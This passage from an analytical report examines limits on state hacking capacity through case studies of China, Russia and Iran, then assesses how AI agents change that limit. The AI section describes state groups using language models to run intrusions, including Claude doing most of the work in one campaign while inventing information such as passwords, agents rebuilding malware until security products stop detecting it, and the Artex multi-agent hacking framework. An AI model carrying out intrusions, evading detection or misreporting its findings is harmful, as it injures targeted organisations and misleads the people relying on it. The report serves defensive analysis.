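Three states assigned hackers to a subject that had barely existed a year earlier, which is hard to reconcile with a general cap on capacity. Some of the apparent rise may reflect better detection, because security agencies were watching vaccine developers closely. Also, many of the victims were universities, which are easier to break into than companies that expect spying.

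The most detailed case is Xu Zewei's. Italian police arrested him in Milan in July 2025, and Italy extradited him to the United States in April 2026. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Xu Zewei, and Zhang Yu* (2023) describes Xu as a general manager at Shanghai Powerock Network, a private company. It alleges that he carried out tasks for the Shanghai State Security Bureau, the city's branch of the MSS, and supervised other employees who did the same. The charges are allegations, and a spokesman for China's foreign ministry accused Washington of fabricating them, according to Vicens.

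The dates below come from the indictment and from the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Arrest of Prolific Chinese State-Sponsored Contract Hacker*.

| Date | What prosecutors say happened |
|---|---|
| 19 February 2020 | Xu tells a bureau officer that he has broken into a research university in Texas |
| 22 February 2020 | The officer tells him to open the mailboxes of particular virologists and immunologists |
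| Late 2020 | Xu and others start exploiting flaws in Microsoft Exchange Server, a widely used email product |
| 30 January 2021 | Xu tells his co-defendant, Zhang Yu, that he has broken into a second Texas university |
| 28 February 2021 | Xu reports his successes to one officer, who sends him to another for a list of further break-ins |
| 2 March 2021 | Microsoft makes the campaign public and names the group behind it HAFNIUM |

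Xu had access to the first university's network three weeks before the World Health Organization called the outbreak a pandemic. Three days after Xu reported this access, the officer named the mailboxes he wanted.

The same people stayed on when the work changed later that year. Xu and Zhang worked together on both campaigns under officers of the same bureau, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Prolific Chinese state-sponsored contract hacker extradited from Italy*. The bureau therefore didn't have to hire a company or retrain a team before attacking Exchange servers. The two campaigns also overlapped. The FBI says the group used the Exchange flaws to steal more research, and one of the new victims was a university. At another victim, an international law firm, the hackers searched the mailboxes for American policymakers and for terms such as "MSS" and "HongKong".

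Zhang worked at a different company, Shanghai Firetech, which paid insurance for only 32 full-time staff, according to *China's Covert Capabilities* by SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne. SentinelLABS contrasts Firetech, which worked on specific tasks from MSS officers, with i-Soon, which often stole data first and then looked for a buyer. The MSS can redirect a contractor that works like Firetech about as easily as its own staff.

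The charges cover only February 2020 to June 2021, so what Xu's team gave up in early 2020 is unknown. It may have been very little. HAFNIUM has long attacked infectious-disease researchers, along with defence contractors, think tanks and universities, so vaccine research was close to its usual work. Firetech's subsidiary in Chongqing also advertised up to 25 internships in the summer of 2018, which is some sign of earlier growth, but that was more than a year before COVID-19 emerged.

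The FBI says that HAFNIUM targeted more than 60,000 American organisations and got into more than 12,700 of them, or about 21 percent. Prosecutors don't attribute all of those break-ins to Xu. If 60 people had shared the work, each would have had more than 200 victims, so most victims probably got an automated break-in and little else. SentinelLABS adds that other Chinese groups and criminals began using the same flaws on an immense scale on 28 February 2021, and that people often wrongly blame HAFNIUM for their attacks.

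The exploit made a campaign of this size possible, and nobody has established how the hackers got it. On 5 January 2021 a Taiwanese researcher known as Orange Tsai announced that he had found a serious flaw. SentinelLABS dates HAFNIUM's attacks to the same month, slightly later than prosecutors do. The firm suggests that the Shanghai bureau may have obtained his research, perhaps by spying on him or through someone at Microsoft, and passed it to its contractors. If so, the contractors supplied the labour but relied on the state for the scarcest input.

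In 2020, Russia seems either to have had spare capacity or to have given up other work without anyone noticing. While Russian intelligence was targeting vaccine research, the SVR also had the staff to operate inside the networks of SolarWinds customers, to whom it had begun sending tampered software updates in March. Within a single team, reallocation best describes the COVID-19 case, although no one has shown that any other target got less attention.

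### Russia after the invasion of Ukraine

Russia's need for intelligence on Ukraine rose sharply before its full-scale invasion on 24 February 2022. Google's *Fog of War* (2023) reports that Russian phishing campaigns against users in Ukraine rose by 250 percent between 2020 and 2022, while campaigns against users in NATO countries rose by more than 300 percent.

If the total amount of Russian phishing had stayed the same, these figures would mean that Ukraine and the NATO countries together received at most 29 percent of it in 2020 (1 ÷ 3.5). Both were long-standing priorities, so their share was probably higher and the total probably grew.

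Some of the extra phishing, however, came from an ally's hackers, who added to what Russia could do alone. Google names PUSHCHA, a Belarusian state group, as the main cause of the rise in NATO countries, and observed that it was busier when Russian groups were quiet. Yet in a chart in the same report, PUSHCHA accounts for only 15.5 percent of the targets in NATO countries, and Fancy Bear, a GRU group, for 77.5 percent. The chart probably includes 2021, when Fancy Bear sent emails to more than 14,000 people around the world in 11 days. A campaign of that size can dominate a count of targets even if it occupies only a handful of people for two weeks.

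Individual groups changed in different ways. Fancy Bear and Sandworm, both GRU groups, intensified their existing work on Ukraine. COLDRIVER, which had usually targeted NATO countries, extended its phishing to Ukrainian government bodies and defence contractors. It also continued to target the West, and in August and September 2022 it tried to steal the passwords of scientists at three American nuclear laboratories. Turla, an FSB group, mostly kept its focus on NATO. Google's account contains no clear example of a Russian group dropping one set of targets to free staff for another.

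Ukraine remained Russia's main target in early 2023. According to Google's *Ukraine remains Russia's biggest cyber focus in 2023* (2023), over 60 percent of the Russian phishing that the company saw from January to March targeted Ukraine. Microsoft put Ukraine's share of Russian operations at 25 percent for 2024–25, but the companies have different customers and count different things, so the lower figure is not evidence of a decline.

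Microsoft's other figures also show no Russian withdrawal from targets outside Ukraine. By June 2022, the company had found Russian intrusion attempts against 128 organisations in 42 other countries, and it judged that 29 percent of the attempts had succeeded. In 2025, it reported 25 percent more Russian activity against NATO countries than in the previous year. Some of this rise may reflect closer monitoring. After the invasion, Google and other companies expanded their work for Ukrainian agencies and shared far more of their findings than in 2020.

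#### The opening pace

Google's Mandiant saw more destructive cyberattacks in Ukraine in the first four months of 2022 than in the previous eight years. Microsoft counted nearly 40 between 23 February and 8 April, or about six a week. Then the pace slowed and the attacks looked less coordinated. A year after the invasion, Moscow seemed unable to keep up its earlier tempo, according to Breaking Defense's *Russian phishing attacks flooded Ukraine, tripled against NATO nations in 2022* (2023).

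Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, argues in *Russia's Wartime Cyber Operations in Ukraine* (2022) that limited capacity was one of the main reasons Russian hacking had little effect on the war. He says hacking has to continue at a very high tempo to matter in so large a war, and Russia could manage that for a few weeks at most. He adds that Moscow made the shortage worse by keeping up its operations against other countries, which took up capacity it could have used in Ukraine.

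Mandiant's evidence supports part of this argument. The first waves often relied on access that Russian hackers had gained months earlier, and the hackers frequently lost that access when victims repaired the damage. Each wave therefore tended to reduce the stock of access available for later attacks. Suppose a unit has saved access to 50 useful networks and breaks into one more each week. It can wipe six a week for ten weeks, but only one a week after that. Visible attacks would then fall by more than 80 percent, even though the team had lost no people or skill.

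Google divides the year into phases that fit this pattern. Attacks continued at a lower level from May to July, the hackers concentrated on keeping footholds in August and September, and a new disruptive campaign ran from October to December. After the first weeks, the hackers tended to destroy data soon after getting in, often through compromised firewalls and routers, which suggests they had few old footholds left. Google thinks the GRU was trying to balance gaining access, collecting intelligence and causing disruption.

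The slowdown has other possible explanations. Ukraine improved its defences with foreign help, and missiles could destroy a power station more reliably than malware. The GRU may also have decided that intelligence was worth more than further disruption. These explanations are compatible with a capacity limit, and the public evidence can't distinguish between them. The decline shows that a program's output in its first weeks can be far above what it can sustain. But the surge depends on preparation, so a target the program had not already entered would not face a similar one.

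Russia's Sandworm group used hack-for-hire services to get its first access to some victims, although Bateman thinks Moscow made too little use of criminals against Ukraine.

The war also changed whom Chinese hackers targeted. CURIOUS GORGE, a group Google attributes to the PLA, had long concentrated on Russia and Mongolia. It then switched to Ukrainian government bodies, and by May 2022 it had also compromised several Russian defence contractors. Mustang Panda, which usually targets Southeast Asia, expanded to European governments and was still targeting European organisations in December. These are some of the clearest examples of groups changing targets because their customers wanted something new. Both groups shifted within months, although Google does not report whether they targeted Mongolia or Southeast Asia any less.

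### China around the 2015 agreement

On 25 September 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would hack companies to steal secrets for commercial advantage. The American security company FireEye examined 72 groups that it believed were working in China or for Chinese interests. Its 2016 study, *Redline Drawn*, found that break-ins in the United States and 25 other countries had been falling since mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement.

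Journalists and researchers have quoted different points from FireEye's monthly data. The figures in the table come from the Council on Foreign Relations' *US-China Cyber Espionage Deal One Year Later*, MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks* (2016) and Dark Reading's *China Still Successfully Hacking US, But Less*.

| Month | Compromises in FireEye's data | Quoted by |
|---|---|---|
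| February 2013 | 60 | Council on Foreign Relations |
| September 2013 | Just over 70 | MIT Technology Review |
| April 2014 | More than 70 | Dark Reading |
| July 2015 | 40 | Dark Reading |
| Start of September 2015 | 10 | MIT Technology Review |
| May 2016 | Fewer than 5 | Dark Reading |

If these readings of the data are right, the count fell by about 30 in the 15 months to July 2015 and by another 30 in the following weeks. FireEye thinks the later drop may have been a deliberate attempt to avoid bad publicity before Xi's visit to Washington. The approaching summit may have caused almost half of the decline, which began before the agreement.

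The monthly figures count active compromises, not new ones. FireEye found only 262 compromises in the whole period, and four months at 70 would already add up to 280, so many compromises must have been counted in several months. If the count averaged 60 over the first 18 months, the average compromise lasted at least four months (60 × 18 ÷ 262).

Better defence can therefore lower the count of active compromises without any change in Chinese effort. Fifteen new break-ins a month, each lasting four months, produce 60 active compromises. If victims find the intruders in two months, the same monthly rate produces only 30. American companies had good reason to look harder after February 2013, when Mandiant published a detailed report on Unit 61398, the PLA unit it called APT1. Faster discovery could explain some of the slow decline, but not a fall from 40 to 10 within weeks.

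FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016) compares the 13 Chinese groups that broke into companies between September 2015 and June 2016 with the 60 to 70 groups that researchers had tracked in 2013. This widely quoted comparison is also misleading, because the 13 include only groups that hit companies in the United States, Europe and Japan, while other Chinese groups were active elsewhere.

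A real decline in Chinese activity is still likely. The directors of the NSA and the CIA both said in 2016 that they were seeing fewer attacks. FireEye also had no commercial reason to exaggerate the decline. When the company announced in August 2016 that it would lay off about a tenth of its staff, its executives blamed the decline.

#### Why the attacks fell

American officials attributed much of the decline to their own pressure. In May 2014 the United States charged five PLA officers with commercial hacking, its first such case against another government's personnel. In April 2015 Obama authorised sanctions on foreign hackers, and by September journalists were reporting that his administration was considering using them against China. The timing fits the officials' explanation, since the decline began soon after the charges and sped up as the threat of sanctions grew.

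James Lewis, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, thought China's internal reforms mattered more. Xi was then purging corrupt officers and trying to stop the army from running private businesses. Some PLA hackers seem to have taken outside work. According to the American charges, one state-owned company hired Unit 61398 to build a secret database of corporate intelligence. If this theory is right, part of the decline came from hackers giving up outside work, which gave the state more of their time without new recruitment.

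The PLA's reorganisation explains the timing less well. Xi created the Strategic Support Force, which brought the military's hackers together, on 31 December 2015, when FireEye's count was already close to its lowest point. Preparations for the reform may have distracted units earlier, but nobody has published evidence of that.

Greg Austin, of the EastWest Institute, suggested that the hackers had become more selective. He argued that they had once copied whatever they could and sorted it later, so they picked up commercial data along with military designs. More precise theft would leave fewer traces. The Council on Foreign Relations likewise warned that the missing attacks might be better hidden. This is probably true of some groups, and it would mean that effort fell by less than the number of detected attacks did.

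Many companies remained at risk despite the decline. Lawfare noted that FireEye's list of victims after the agreement still included American semiconductor firms and a healthcare company. FireEye found no sign of a coordinated change among the active groups. Each group seemed to adapt separately to its mission, its resources and the public exposure of its operations.

#### Where the effort went

China kept the program running. While attacks on Western companies were falling, FireEye saw Chinese groups targeting organisations in Russia and the Asia-Pacific region. Hmaidi calls the fall after the agreement short-term and reports that Chinese hacking has grown considerably in volume and sophistication since 2016. By then the MSS and its contractors were taking over work that the PLA had done. *A three-beat waltz*, a study by the French security company Sekoia, linked most Chinese operations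 from 2021 onward to the MSS.

The MSS operations that replaced the PLA's were probably better. Kozy thinks the MSS has in many ways surpassed the PLA's earlier "smash-and-grab" intrusions. The case looks like reallocation followed by expansion, with the PLA turning to military work and the MSS building up its own supply of hackers. The evidence that effort shifted from Western companies to targets in Russia and Asia is only moderate, because no one has monthly figures for Russia or Asia to compare with FireEye's figures for Western companies. It would have been a mistake to read the quiet months of 2016 as a loss of capacity.

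### Iran at war

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, and the two countries fought for twelve days. Israel had already been the main target of Iran's hackers, so a large share of them could work on the war without switching to a different target country.

Radware, a company that sells protection against floods of internet traffic, reported a 700 percent increase in attacks on Israel within two days. Much of the visible activity came from volunteer groups that knocked websites offline or claimed thefts they could not prove. Volunteers can quickly multiply the number of attacks, but few of them could break into a well-defended network.

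The rise against American targets was smaller. Nozomi Networks, which monitors industrial systems, counted 28 attacks by Iranian groups in May and June, mostly on American transport and manufacturing companies, compared with 12 in March and April. Forty attacks are too few to establish a trend, and some of the 28 took place before the war. On 30 June American agencies said they had seen no sign of a coordinated Iranian campaign in the United States.

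Iranian state groups appear to have used their existing skills and access for the war. Amazon's security researchers found that MuddyWater, a group within Iran's intelligence ministry, had set up a server in May 2025. On 17 June the group used it to access live camera feeds from Jerusalem, and six days later Iran fired missiles at the city. Israeli officials said that Iran was using hacked cameras to see where its missiles landed. Hijacking a poorly protected camera takes little skill, so the war made this access more valuable without requiring better hacking.

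Another group, which works for the IRGC, sent deceptive messages to Israeli journalists, security experts and computer science professors. These targets were topical, but Check Point, the Israeli security company that described the campaign, has followed similar operations by the group for years.

Iran's government also cut most of the country off from the internet in the middle of the war, which may have disrupted some of its hackers' operations. Meanwhile, a group widely thought to have ties to Israel attacked an Iranian bank and destroyed about $90 million held by Nobitex, an Iranian cryptocurrency exchange. Because defence and attack draw on the same skills, some of Iran's hackers may have had to help with repairs.

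After the United States joined Israel in a larger air campaign in February 2026, an American company suffered a more damaging attack. In March, the medical equipment maker Stryker reported a worldwide disruption to its Microsoft systems. Handala, a group that researchers link to Iran's intelligence ministry, claimed responsibility and said it had wiped the company's devices. A single lucky break-in can lead to an attack this severe, so the incident doesn't show that Iran's cyber program had grown.

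Volunteers increased the volume of Iranian activity, while the skilled groups seem to have redirected the resources they already had. Limited capacity for difficult operations would also explain why so few serious attacks became public, but so would secrecy, since Israel and its companies have reasons not to disclose wartime damage.

### The cases against the predictions

The table separates Russian phishing from Russian destructive attacks because they suggest different outcomes. Distinguishing reallocation from expansion requires evidence on other targets. This evidence is the weakest part of every case because security companies rarely publish comparable figures for targets that a state no longer prioritizes.

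| Case | Effort against the target whose value changed | Effort against other targets | Total effort | Best fit | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 research, 2020 | Rose within weeks | No recorded fall | Unknown | Reallocation within existing teams | Medium |
| Russian phishing, 2020 to 2022 | Rose to 3.5 times its earlier level in Ukraine | Also rose in NATO countries, with Belarusian help | Rose in volume, less clearly in labour | Expansion, with some reallocation | Medium |
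| Russian destructive attacks, 2022 | Surged, then fell within months | Operations abroad continued | Above the sustainable level at first | Cap, after a surge from saved access | Medium |
| Chinese commercial spying, 2014 to 2016 | Fell by more than 90 percent in FireEye's count | Continued in Russia and Asia, with no monthly figures | Probably dipped, then grew after 2016 | Reallocation, then expansion | Medium for the fall, low for where the effort went |
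| Iran at war, 2025 and 2026 | Rose sharply in volume, little in quality | Some rise in the United States | Rose, largely through volunteers | Expansion of simple attacks, reallocation or a cap for difficult ones | Low |

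## How far AI loosens the limit on labour

Each of those surges took people, drawn from other tasks, an ally, a contractor or volunteers. Since 2025 some hacking groups have also given work to AI agents, language models that run software tools and choose their next step from the results. If agents take over tasks that used to fill a share s of an operator's hours, each operator can handle 1/(1 − s) times as many operations. That is twice as many at 50 percent, five times at 80 percent and ten times at 90 percent. The gain therefore depends heavily on how long the remaining human tasks take.

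### Thirty targets and four break-ins

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, detected a spying campaign that used the model. Anthropic's *Disrupting AI espionage* attributes the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it calls GTG-1002. The group tried to break into roughly thirty organisations, including large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. As many as four attempts succeeded, according to Mint's *Chinese hackers used Anthropic’s AI to automate cyberattacks*. Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work, and people intervened at a handful of points to approve a step, stop it or question a result.

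If those percentages measure hours, each operator could cover five to ten times as many targets, but the gain may be much smaller if they measure actions. An agent can send hundreds of routine queries while a person decides whether one result is worth pursuing, so it could perform 90 percent of the actions and save only half of the person's time.

Someone also has to check what the agent reports. Claude sometimes made up information, including passwords, according to BNO News' *China-backed hackers used AI to launch one of the first autonomous cyberattacks* (2025). Suppose a target used to take an operator ten hours, and an agent now does eight hours of that work but adds an hour of checking. The operator still spends three hours on the target, so output rises by a factor of 3.3, instead of the five it would reach without checking.

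Four successes in thirty attempts is about 13 percent. A group that will take any target can accept that rate because it loses little from each failure. The rate is much less useful to a state that wants one particular company's secrets.

Outside experts could check little of Anthropic's account. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, an American AI-risk group, praised the company's openness but asked how it had noticed the attack and linked it to China, and which agencies and companies had been targeted. Fox Business' *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations* adds that no independent agency had confirmed the attribution to China, which the Chinese embassy called "unfounded speculation". Analysts at ASPI, an Australian think tank, also noted that Anthropic had not explained how it detected the campaign. In Homeland Security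 Newswire's *AI-enabled Intrusions* (2025), they still accepted that AI reduces the human effort behind sophisticated operations, and thought China's many hacking groups were well placed to use it on an industrial scale. Anthropic's own interests were mixed, because the case embarrassed the company but also advertised its model's abilities.

### A Russian group's automated toolkit

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes later cases, including GTG-20006, a Russian espionage group. Anthropic says its findings fit public reports linking the group to Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for the SVR hackers also known as Cozy Bear. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, including ministries, embassies, think tanks and drone manufacturers.

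The group used AI at every stage from drawing up the first list of targets to sorting hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. AI may have saved the most labour in tool development. The group's AI agents monitored whether security products had started to detect its malware and, if so, rebuilt the malware until it escaped detection, which was once work for a skilled developer. The human operator mainly stepped in to adjust the automated workflows. Anthropic concludes that AI has shifted the burden back onto defenders, though it adds that attackers can outpace new detections "at least in theory".

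Nobody can calculate output per person from these facts, because Anthropic refers to several operators without saying how many. It nevertheless claims that AI has "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between well-resourced state operations and individuals. As evidence, it cites a political activist, several criminals and a state spy, each of whom sustained attacks on many victims. Anthropic judges that each of these campaigns would have required many skilled people a year earlier, but it had no similar operation without AI for comparison. The company also chose the most notable cases it had found, and it sees only the hackers who use its models.

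Even if the claim is right, it concerns the gap between individuals and states, and is little evidence of whether the best state teams can now do anything they couldn't do before. It suggests that a state could buy more from very small suppliers, such as the Chinese start-up of about ten people that used a chatbot to help write its hacking software. A narrower gap also makes state programs harder to measure. Anthropic warns that an operation's sophistication no longer reliably shows who is behind it, so investigators may mistake a few students for a government unit.

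### More flaws from fewer researchers

According to Anthropic, GTG-10007 is a group of Chinese-speaking operators, probably in Changsha, that targeted about fifty organisations. Two of the operators were undergraduates. One member had interned at a security company and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at Qi An Xin, the larger company that some i-Soon employees hoped to join. Anthropic describes the operation as espionage but doesn't name a state customer.

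The group's agents searched for software flaws around the clock, even when their owners were away. One workflow, aimed at network appliances, produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a single month. Google attributed about ten zero-days to Chinese espionage groups in all of 2025, but it counted only flaws that attackers had used on real victims, whereas some of the students' findings may be duplicates or impossible to exploit. If twelve of them worked, they would be worth about $1.2 million at the price that the broker Crowdfense offers for a firewall or router exploit.

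This group was still short of people. Its AI agents examined government networks in several regions, but its operators did hands-on work only against victims in China. The operators may have preferred to practise at home, but agents that keep finding possible ways in also produce more leads than a few people can follow.

State groups use AI for exploit research and tool development. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) reported that APT45, a North Korean group, had sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and test exploits for them. Google thinks the resulting stock of exploits would be impractical to manage without AI. APT27, a Chinese group, used Google's Gemini model to speed up work on software that probably manages a relay network, a job that would otherwise occupy a tool developer. But the first zero-day exploit that Google believes attackers developed with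 AI belonged to criminals.

China's supply of flaws has depended on a handful of elite researchers, so automating even part of their work would matter. The public cases mostly involve known flaws, or routers and other appliances. They are weaker evidence about phones and browsers, for which an exploit costs fifteen to seventy times as much as one for a firewall.

### Artex

Artex is software that divides an intrusion among several language model agents, giving them hacking tools and a shared record of what they have found. It has no built-in model, so users connect one. A Chinese engineer released it in July 2026 as a free tool for testing defences and withdrew it in October because of abuse, but copies still circulate, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX*.

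Vapor Panda, a Chinese group that CrowdStrike has tracked since 2021, began using Artex, an AI penetration-testing platform, on 17 October. Over the next 11 days the group attacked more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries from a single Artex control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026). A person still gave instructions in Chinese at decision points. National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed* quotes CrowdStrike's assessment that a single operator can probably pursue more targets this way than by hand.

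CrowdStrike confirmed in its own report that the hackers worked inside nine of the organisations. According to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026), the company told the news site CyberScoop that the hackers had compromised about 140, including probable intrusions. The success rate was therefore about 4 percent if only confirmed intrusions are counted, or about 70 percent if probable ones are included.

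In this campaign, Vapor Panda seems to have expanded its targeting without hiring more people. It had previously targeted governments, think tanks and energy companies. With Artex, it added pharmaceutical, semiconductor, nuclear and defence companies while still attacking foreign ministries and think tanks. However, nobody outside the group knows whether it also added staff, and 11 days is too short to show whether it can keep up this pace.

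On 4 December 2026 the New York Times, citing US officials, reported that hackers linked to China had probably used Artex to breach several American agencies. Gulf News' *US agency breaches raise alarm* says the report connected the tool to suspected intrusions at the Agriculture Department and the FBI's National Crime Information Center. An official told the Associated Press that a CIA breach described in earlier coverage affected an unclassified system for analysing public information, and that the agency had resolved the problem.

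This evidence is thinner than CrowdStrike's. An FBI alert about Artex on 13 November did not connect the tool to these breaches or attribute them to China. According to Republic World's *China-Linked Hackers Target FBI, CIA Networks Using AI-Powered Tool Artex*, it was unclear how far the hackers had got, or whether this was more than the opportunistic probing seen in earlier years. Officials did find it unusual that so many intrusions happened at once, a pattern one would expect if a small crew could now attack several agencies in parallel. The Straits Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* says that when Reuters followed up the story, the FBI and CISA declined to comment and the Chinese embassy complained of politically motivated disinformation.

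Attackers quickly began using agents more. In March 2026, Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* described their use of agents as early experiments that Microsoft had not yet seen at scale. CrowdStrike counted about 45 attacks with agents in September and 126 partway through October. Some of the increase may be because investigators had learned what traces to look for.

### Which stages agents now perform

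Together, the cases cover every stage of an operation after tasking.

| Stage | Work that agents did | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Tasking | None reported | |
| Target research | Built target lists from public information | GTG-20006 |
| Gaining access | Ran phishing campaigns | GTG-20006 |
| Moving through the network | Mapped it in about five hours | Kaspersky's case |
| Copying data | Extracted and sorted hundreds of gigabytes | GTG-20006 |
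| Maintaining access | Rebuilt malware after security products detected it | GTG-20006 |
| Analysis | Summarised and scored public documents | GTG-10007 |

Kaspersky, a Russian security company, published the network-mapping case in November 2026, and Help Net Security reported the timeline. Chinese-speaking operators attacked educational institutions in Africa and Latin America. They broke in by hand, looked around for about a day and then did nothing for two weeks. They then installed an agent, which completed its initial tasks in two minutes and mapped the network in about five hours. A few days later it spread to other machines and exported a database in under an hour.

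The operation lasted about 18 days, but the agent's recorded work took about six hours, so an agent ten times as fast would have shortened the operation by less than 2 percent. When a program is short of people, however, operators' hours matter more than the operation's length, because a crew waiting on one victim can work on another.

### From commands to completed attacks

Published measures of AI's effect on hacking differ by more than a factor of ten.

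| What the figure measures | By hand or before AI | With AI | Increase | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commands an hour | Up to 40 | Over 1,500 | At least 38 times | The Vanguard USA |
| Targets per operator, if work means hours | 1 | 5 to 10 | 5 to 10 times | Calculated from Mint's figures |
| Attacks by Chinese state-linked groups | 1 | More than 2 | More than double | The Straits Times |

The number of commands is the worst guide to capacity, because an agent can run hundreds of useless ones. The number of attacks is closer to what a state wants. TeamT5, a Taiwanese research firm, said in August 2026 that Chinese state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI for mundane tasks and for developing malware. The Straits Times gave supporting examples from scripts and logs that TeamT5 had obtained. One group used a DeepSeek model to write exploit code,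 and another used it to collect 1,000 internet addresses.

However, the article gives no baseline, period or counting method for the doubling. A doubling would be a much larger change if TeamT5 counts campaigns than if it counts victims, since a single campaign like Vapor Panda's could double the number of victims. Part of the increase may also come from automated attacks leaving more traces, or from some groups hiring staff. If the staff and the kind of target stayed the same, a doubling would mean that AI had taken over about half of the operators' hours. That share seems more plausible for a whole program than the 80 to 90 percent in one campaign, since not every group or task will have changed.

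More attempts don't necessarily bring more results. Palo Alto Networks, an American security company, followed a Chinese-speaking hacker who used an agent to choose and attack targets. The agent tried three times to exploit flaws by itself and failed each time, while the hacker's few successes came from manual work, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits*. He did not fully compromise any intended target.

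Stronger models can do more in tests. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, found that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 could both complete simulated multi-step network intrusions without human help. The hackers in Anthropic's cases used less capable Claude models, and Vapor Panda relied mostly on DeepSeek, so these cases may understate what a state could do with the best models. But simulations can overstate it, because security staff at a real target change their behaviour when they notice something suspicious, and a mistake can end the operation.

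After the Vapor Panda campaign, Rohit Nambiar of Google's threat intelligence group said there was still no evidence of hacking without any human involvement, according to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*. But outsiders may not see the most advanced work, because states can run open models on their own computers, where no AI company can monitor their use. In Infosecurity Magazine, Colin Ferris of the security company Silverfort warns against inferring a state's full capability from individual incidents.

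### What stays scarce

The first scarce input is judgement about targets. People chose the targets in Anthropic's cases, where they also reviewed the stolen data, and in the Vapor Panda and Kaspersky cases, where they also set the goals. An agent could easily produce a list of companies, but people would still have to judge which secrets ministers need, how soon they need them, and whether a break-in is worth the risk of sanctions. Attempts that take less labour also make more work for officials, who have to decide which of the many new footholds to pursue.

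AI does not make human sources or physical access easier to get. A model could have written the MSS officer's messages in the jet-engine case, but the officer would still have had to win the insider's trust, and the insider would still have had to plug in the USB drive. A program that needs an insider at an AI company would likewise need recruiters, false identities and time.

Another scarce input is patience inside a closely watched network. The FBI says that Artex generates noisy traffic that may set off alarms, but that the attack can move too fast for defenders to coordinate a response. In several cases a different Chinese group, Storm-0940, used Artex to gain privileged access to cloud systems within three hours. That speed is useful for a theft that is over before the victim reacts, but much less useful to Volt Typhoon, which wants to remain unnoticed for years. An agent that makes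 1,500 requests an hour would be easy to spot in a quiet network. Hackers can tell an agent to work slowly, but then they lose much of the gain in output.

Spending on computing has begun to replace some spending on wages. Models read and write text in pieces called tokens, and in one intrusion Vapor Panda's planning agents read about 1.4 billion of them. At an assumed price of 10 cents per million tokens, that would cost $140, far less than a month's pay for one of i-Soon's technical staff. At $5 per million, it would cost $7,000, at least three months' pay for most of them. The higher cost may explain why TeamT5 had seen no attacks using Kimi K3, a stronger Chinese model that its researchers think is too expensive for hackers.

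Vapor Panda may have avoided some of these costs by running models on its own computers, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *China-linked hackers target Korean foreign policy organizations using AI tools*. Other hackers steal access to AI. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* reports that Amazon found a campaign in which hackers used stolen account keys to pay for AI that searched for more keys. A large state program could do either more easily than it could hire thousands of engineers, but it would still compete with its country's AI companies for chips.

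Reliable access to the strongest models is harder to get. A program that depends on an American company's model can lose access suddenly, as GTG-1002 did when Anthropic closed its accounts. The company can also see what the program is doing. Open models avoid both problems, and the FBI found that DeepSeek's cheaper models were the most common choice among Artex users. But open models make less capable agents. That may hardly matter against a poorly protected supplier, but it could determine whether an attack succeeds against a company with excellent security. States therefore have a reason to steal better models.

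### Three times the routine output

The imaginary program described earlier has 6,000 operators, but its ten specialist teams can manage only 20 difficult operations a year, which occupy 300 operators. Suppose each of the other 5,700 completes two routine operations a year, and AI then triples the speed of routine work but doesn't help the specialists.

| Work that AI speeds up | Routine operations | Difficult operations | Input that limits difficult work |
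|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11,400 | 20 | Specialist teams |
| Routine operations, three times as fast | 34,200 | 20 | Specialist teams |
| Routine operations and the routine 40 percent of specialists' work, three times as fast | About 33,600 | 27 | Specialist teams |
| Routine operations three times as fast, all specialist work twice as fast | About 32,800 | 36 | Exploits |

In the second row, the program completes 22,800 more routine operations but no more difficult ones. It could instead keep its routine output at 11,400 and free 3,800 operators. They could form more than 250 extra teams of 15, but none of these teams could start a difficult operation until a specialist team was available.

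The third row is probably more realistic, because specialists also test code, write documentation and rebuild old tools. If 40 percent of the six months they spend on each operation is routine work, AI cuts those 2.4 months to 0.8. An operation then takes 4.4 months of a specialist team's time, and the ten teams can support 27 a year instead of 20. In the last row, exploits become the limit, so the program would gain nothing more from faster specialists unless AI also found more flaws.

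Extra routine attempts can still threaten a well-defended target if each has a small chance of success. If each attempt has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance, 100 attempts have about a 10 percent chance of at least one success, and 300 have about a 26 percent chance. The increase would be smaller if the agents shared their methods, as teams with the same training do, because their attempts would not be independent.

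### Defenders automate too

Attackers' gains in output may not last, because defenders can use the same technology. Anthropic used Claude to analyse much of the data in its GTG-1002 investigation. Google's Big Sleep agent searches for software flaws, and its CodeMender agent fixes them. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike says that AI makes familiar attacks faster and more numerous, but that organisations can still detect and stop them if they monitor their systems around the clock.

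In the imaginary program, each exploit works against three difficult targets before somebody discovers it. If automated defence halved that number, the program's 12 exploits would support only 18 difficult operations a year, fewer than before it had AI. It would need 24 exploits to get back to 36 operations. A workflow like the Changsha students' might find them, but Google or another company might find and fix the same flaws first.

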